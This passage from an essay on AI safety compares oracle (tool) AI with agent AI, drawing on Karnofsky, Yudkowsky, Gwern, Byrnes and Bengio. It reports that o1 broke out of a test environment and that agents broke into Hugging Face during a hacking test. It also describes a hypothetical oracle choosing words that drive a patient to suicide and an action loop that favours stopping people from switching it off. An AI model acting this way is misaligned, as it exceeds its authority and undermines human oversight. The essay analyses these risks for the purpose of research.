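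- *Contest* rewards the oracle only if its pick did better. The steady project beats every ordinary one and has an even chance against the gamble, so it wins 97% of the time. The gamble wins only half the time, so the oracle names the steady project.

A foundation that hopes for breakthroughs should therefore use the first rule.

It also matters that the panel doesn't know which project the oracle picked. If the panel knew and gave that project 18 extra marks, an ordinary project would win as often as the steady one under the second rule, and the oracle would have no reason to prefer the better project.

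This method produces a grade in every round, but each grade requires the foundation to give one grant to a random project. With the counterfactual oracle, the foundation funds two random teams only after an erasure. At a 1% erasure rate, 100 rounds would produce about one grade and two random grants, compared with 100 of each under this method. Each grade takes a year under either design, so the oracle would have to learn most of what it knows from other sources, such as records of past projects.

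*Contest* imagines choosing among a million projects. People can check 20 proposals for anything dangerous, but they can't check a million.

### Work that doesn't fit

Neither oracle can hold a long conversation to clarify what somebody means, because each reply would affect the next question, but a single-episode oracle has to receive its reward before anyone asks another question. This excludes many people with vague problems, such as the doctor who wants to know whether a drug is "good for patients", because they often work out what to ask by talking it through.

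Limited oracles are also poorly suited to open-ended design. A list of possible answers can't include a battery that nobody has thought of, and an automatic grader can't judge one without a written test of what makes a battery good. If engineers can write that test, they can search for a design through yes-or-no questions, but a battery that passes could still catch fire if they left fire safety out of the test.

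Some tasks have too many possible outcomes for a single answer to cover. A complete plan for 20 experiments in a row, each with two possible results, would need about a million branches. Scientists can avoid this by asking the oracle a new question after each result, but a self-driving car can't wait for a person to do that.

### Karnofsky's tools

These limits give people a reason to let the system do more. In a 2012 critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a very capable AI could be useful without becoming an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument.

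Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. It has no goal that tricking the user would serve. He divided such programs into two steps. The first uses the available data to calculate which action would score best on some measure. The second either displays the result, which makes the program a tool, or carries out the action, which makes it an agent. Programmers can usually choose which second step to write, so he thought we should expect advanced AI to work as a tool by default. If the tool needed more data, it could display what to collect and why, and people could decide whether to collect it.

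Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that displaying the result is harder than it sounds. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a move, but the full reason for the move was a search through a huge number of positions. Similarly, an oracle might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could verify by reasoning that the protein would fold as predicted.

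The obvious remedy is to have the program choose explanations that people will understand correctly, but it would then be choosing its words for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrows a commenter's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair, which makes the report true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

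That example works only if the program takes the patient's reaction into account when choosing the report, which a consequence-blind oracle wouldn't do. The point about explanations is harder to avoid. Scientists can make and test the protein without understanding why it works, but many recommendations can't be tested this way.

Yudkowsky also doubted that most software resembles Google Maps. A car, for example, adjusts its fuel mix without asking the driver, because asking would be too slow and the driver's advice wouldn't help.

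Later events have partly supported both men. General-purpense language models at first only displayed text, much as Karnofsky expected, and his two steps can be separated, because a command the model prints can either be shown to a person or run by a scaffold. But this also made the display step easy to replace. Laboratories trained their text predictors further to complete tasks and connected them to scaffolds that act on their outputs. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, attributes this to business sense, since users want agents. It also cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests.

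### Why agents tend to win

Gwern predicted this pressure in 2016 in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Part of the argument is about speed. If a person who approves each trade accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. As the software improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay, so firms have more reason to remove the approval step. Gwern adds that customers mostly want results rather than advice, as when someone asks for directions because they want to get to the destination.

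Gwern also argues that agents can become more intelligent than tools because they choose their own data and computations. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest harmful dose of a drug, between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, to within 1 milligram. They need 10 tests if they always test the middle of the remaining range, but roughly a thousand if they choose doses at random. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, the Go program that first learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

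Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent with enough data can do at least as well as a tool, because it can learn when acting doesn't help and decline to act in those cases.

The economic argument has held up well. The argument about intelligence has held up less well, because choosing useful data doesn't always require an agent. An oracle can recommend the next dose, and a researcher can test it and report the result. A researcher can do this for 10 tests, but not for the millions of games that AlphaGo played. Some of Gwern's other examples don't involve agents in the sense used here. For example, a network that concentrates on part of its input directs its own computation, but it doesn't choose an action for its effects on the world. Bengio, who wants to train predictors on existing data, told 80,000 Hours that learning to predict text has worked better than reinforcement learning.

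In July 2026, some OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. This is strong evidence that agents with tools can do serious harm without anybody asking them to. It isn't evidence that oracles are safe, because nobody gave an oracle of similar ability the same opportunity. A system limited to text couldn't have broken in by itself, but it could have written instructions for a person or a scaffold to carry out.

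### Stopping at oracles

Steve Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, argues that a safe oracle would be worth having even if agents have such a competitive advantage. He assumes that somebody has already built a safe and capable oracle. However good a safe design is, he says, somebody will want to try a more powerful and less safe one, so people will have to agree to stop somewhere. If the oracle isn't capable enough, people can ask it to help design a better one before they stop.

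Byrnes thinks oracles are a good place to stop because the rule that an advanced AI may only put pixels on a screen is simple, and outside auditors might be able to check it. A rule that allowed agents with a limited effect on the world would need a definition of "limited", which people would argue about endlessly. He also expects that turning an oracle into a dangerous agent would take more technical work than removing the restraints from a safe agent.

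That last expectation now looks weak, since ordinary code can turn a language model into an agent. Byrnes had warned that the barrier might be low or absent, and in 2022 he added a note that the post had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking. The case for a simple rule is stronger, since it would have forbidden the tools that the agents used against Hugging Face. But companies would now have to give up agents that their customers already rely on. One commenter also expected any organisation benefiting from its AI to insist that the next upgrade was still too narrow for the rule to apply.

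### Building an agent out of answers

A short program can turn an oracle into an agent.

1. The program describes the current situation and lists some possible actions.
2. For each action, it asks the oracle, "If we do this, how likely is X?"
3. It carries out the action with the highest probability.
4. It records what happened and starts again.

The combined system is an agent, because it chooses actions for their effects on the world. One contest entry, "Superintelligent Agents", instead has the operator ask the oracle to predict what a committee would recommend doing next, and then do it. The committee can recommend further questions, so it can compare several actions before choosing one. In an erasure, a real committee meets and makes a recommendation, which is used to grade the oracle's prediction.

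Someone who asks only for plans might build such an agent by accident. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan makes good use of everything the person has, including the AI. A company that asks how to raise its profits may be told to put the AI in charge of sales. The company could avoid this by asking only for plans that people would carry out, though these may be worse.

Some of the oracle's safety properties survive in the loop.

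| Property of the oracle | In the loop |
|---|---|
| Its forecasts are honest | Survives |
| It has no goal of its own | Survives, but the loop now pursues X |
| Its forecasts are right on average | Fails for the actions that the loop chooses |
| It picks each answer from a short, checked list | Survives, but nobody has checked the sequences of answers |
| People decide what to do with its answers | Lost, unless the program waits for approval |

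The loop gives no weight to anything that X leaves out. If people might switch the loop off before it achieves X, actions that stop them will score well. One advantage over many trained agents is that X appears in ordinary code, which people can read and change.

Choosing the action with the highest estimate is a problem even if the oracle's errors are random. Suppose 1,000 actions each have a 50% chance of success, and the oracle's estimates follow a bell curve around the truth with a typical error of 5 percentage points. The loop will choose the action with the highest estimate, about 66%, but that action's chance of success is still 50%. For the same reason, a loop that looks for the safest action will favour actions whose danger the oracle has underestimated.

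### Bengio's agent, its cost and its timing

Bengio nevertheless thinks an honest predictor is the right foundation for a capable agent, provided that training keeps the agent away from actions whose harm the predictor can't reliably assess. The predictor would estimate how reliable each of its answers is. This addresses the selection problem directly, but it won't catch errors in answers that the predictor rates as reliable.

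Bengio also answers Gwern's argument that agents learn faster. A good predictor can calculate how much an experiment should reduce its uncertainty, so an agent built on it could choose the most informative experiments that weren't too likely to hurt anyone. It could also learn practical skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next.

He expects a predictor to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size, because the training methods would be nearly the same. A company that trained an equally capable predictor to monitor its existing agents would need roughly twice the computing power. A frontier model would cost billions of dollars. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, wrote that LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support.

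Wiblin reports the critics' objection that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because frontier AI is advancing so fast and is so expensive to match. He also explained why many safety researchers prefer to patch existing systems. If patches could cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, they would do four times as much good as a later method that cut it from 10% to zero. Bengio replied that people should try both, since his research would cost a fraction of what the companies spend. He plans to release early versions without the full guarantees and improve them if there is time.

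The objection is strongest against the agent, which has to compete with the best products on the market. It is weaker against the guardrail, because companies could add that to agents they already have, and Bengio thinks a model specialised in predicting harm would need less computing power. A company would still have to accept some cost and delay while its rivals kept going.

### Harm from an oracle that works

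Even Google Maps can do harm when its calculations are correct. Gwern mentions Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower. Suppose 4,000 commuters can choose between two routes, each with a motorway that always takes 45 minutes and a bridge that takes one minute for every 100 cars. If they split evenly, everyone takes 65 minutes.

Now suppose an app discovers a lane that lets drivers use both bridges and neither motorway. The first driver to try it takes only 40 minutes. Once all 4,000 use it, each bridge takes 40 minutes and the journey takes 80, which is 15 minutes longer than before. An app that predicted this perfectly would still recommend the lane to each driver, because a driver who went back to a motorway alone would take 85 minutes.

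People also tend to stop checking a system that is usually right. Suppose a hospital asks an oracle 100 questions a day, and one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong. If the staff check every answer and catch nine errors in ten, one dangerous answer gets through about every 100 days. If they come to trust the oracle and check only one answer in ten, one gets through about every 11 days.

Requiring a person to approve every answer won't help much if the person has lost the skill to judge the answers. Gwern describes this happening in "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help. At first the human players chose most of the moves, but by about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Gwern also cites Armstrong's warning that an AI's summary of a plan may leave out a drawback that people would care about, so a reader who relies on the summary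 wouldn't know to check for it.

An honest oracle is also useful to people with bad intentions. A dictator could use a prediction oracle to find out which of his critics is most likely to lead a protest next month. A specified-question oracle that can find the least toxic compound on a list can also find the most toxic one if somebody reverses the scoring. Restricting the form of the answers doesn't prevent either use. Guardrails or access limits might help, but the people in charge of the oracle can remove them.

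Bostrom, whom Gwern quotes, warned that an oracle could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is probably more likely than people accidentally losing control of AI, because he sees a technical way to prevent that loss of control. He would like countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another.

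### Asking an oracle to solve alignment

Karnofsky thought that a very capable tool could help so much with designing a safe agent that it would make the earlier research unnecessary. Byrnes similarly suggests asking an oracle how to build a safe agent. If this worked, people would need a limited oracle for only a short time, so its competitive disadvantages would matter much less.

The main objection is that an oracle able to solve alignment would need the planning ability that makes agents dangerous. Yudkowsky uses the comparison of the Rubik's Cube, where researchers needed about 30 years and a great deal of computing to show that 20 moves are always enough to solve it. To improve on human solutions to such problems, an oracle would have to do original research and write its own programs. For alignment, it would probably also have to invent new concepts, choose experiments and change its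 approach when the results were surprising.

Nobody can write out all of that in advance, for the same reason that 20 experiments need a million branches. The oracle might therefore recommend running another AI to do the research, and people would have to align that AI first. Or it might ask to see each result and reply with an instruction the researchers couldn't understand, so they would be carrying out its plan without being able to judge it. *Tools versus agents* adds that developers may be unable to create a superintelligent system without giving it goals at some stage, and would then have to make sure they had removed those goals.

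The reply is that a system can plan its own reasoning without planning to change the world. A program that searches for a proof may break the problem into parts and abandon methods that fail, but it doesn't need any goals beyond the proof. Mathematical results from 2026 only partly support this reply. The formal proofs could be trusted whatever the prover's aims, but OpenAI used agents to produce the Navier-Stokes proof, so its success doesn't show that a system without agents could have done the same work.

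People don't have to ask an oracle to solve a whole research problem. They could ask which of 20 experiments a panel will find most useful, run that experiment, and decide for themselves what the result means. They could also ask for proofs of particular theorems or predictions of next year's best papers. People would do the planning that connects one question to the next. This would be slower than handing over the research, and some questions might still be hard enough that answering them requires a dangerous planner.

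The reply seems good enough to justify trying to get this kind of help. It is much weaker for a complete solution, because researchers don't yet have a test for whether a proposed solution is correct, and a wrong one could still convince a panel.
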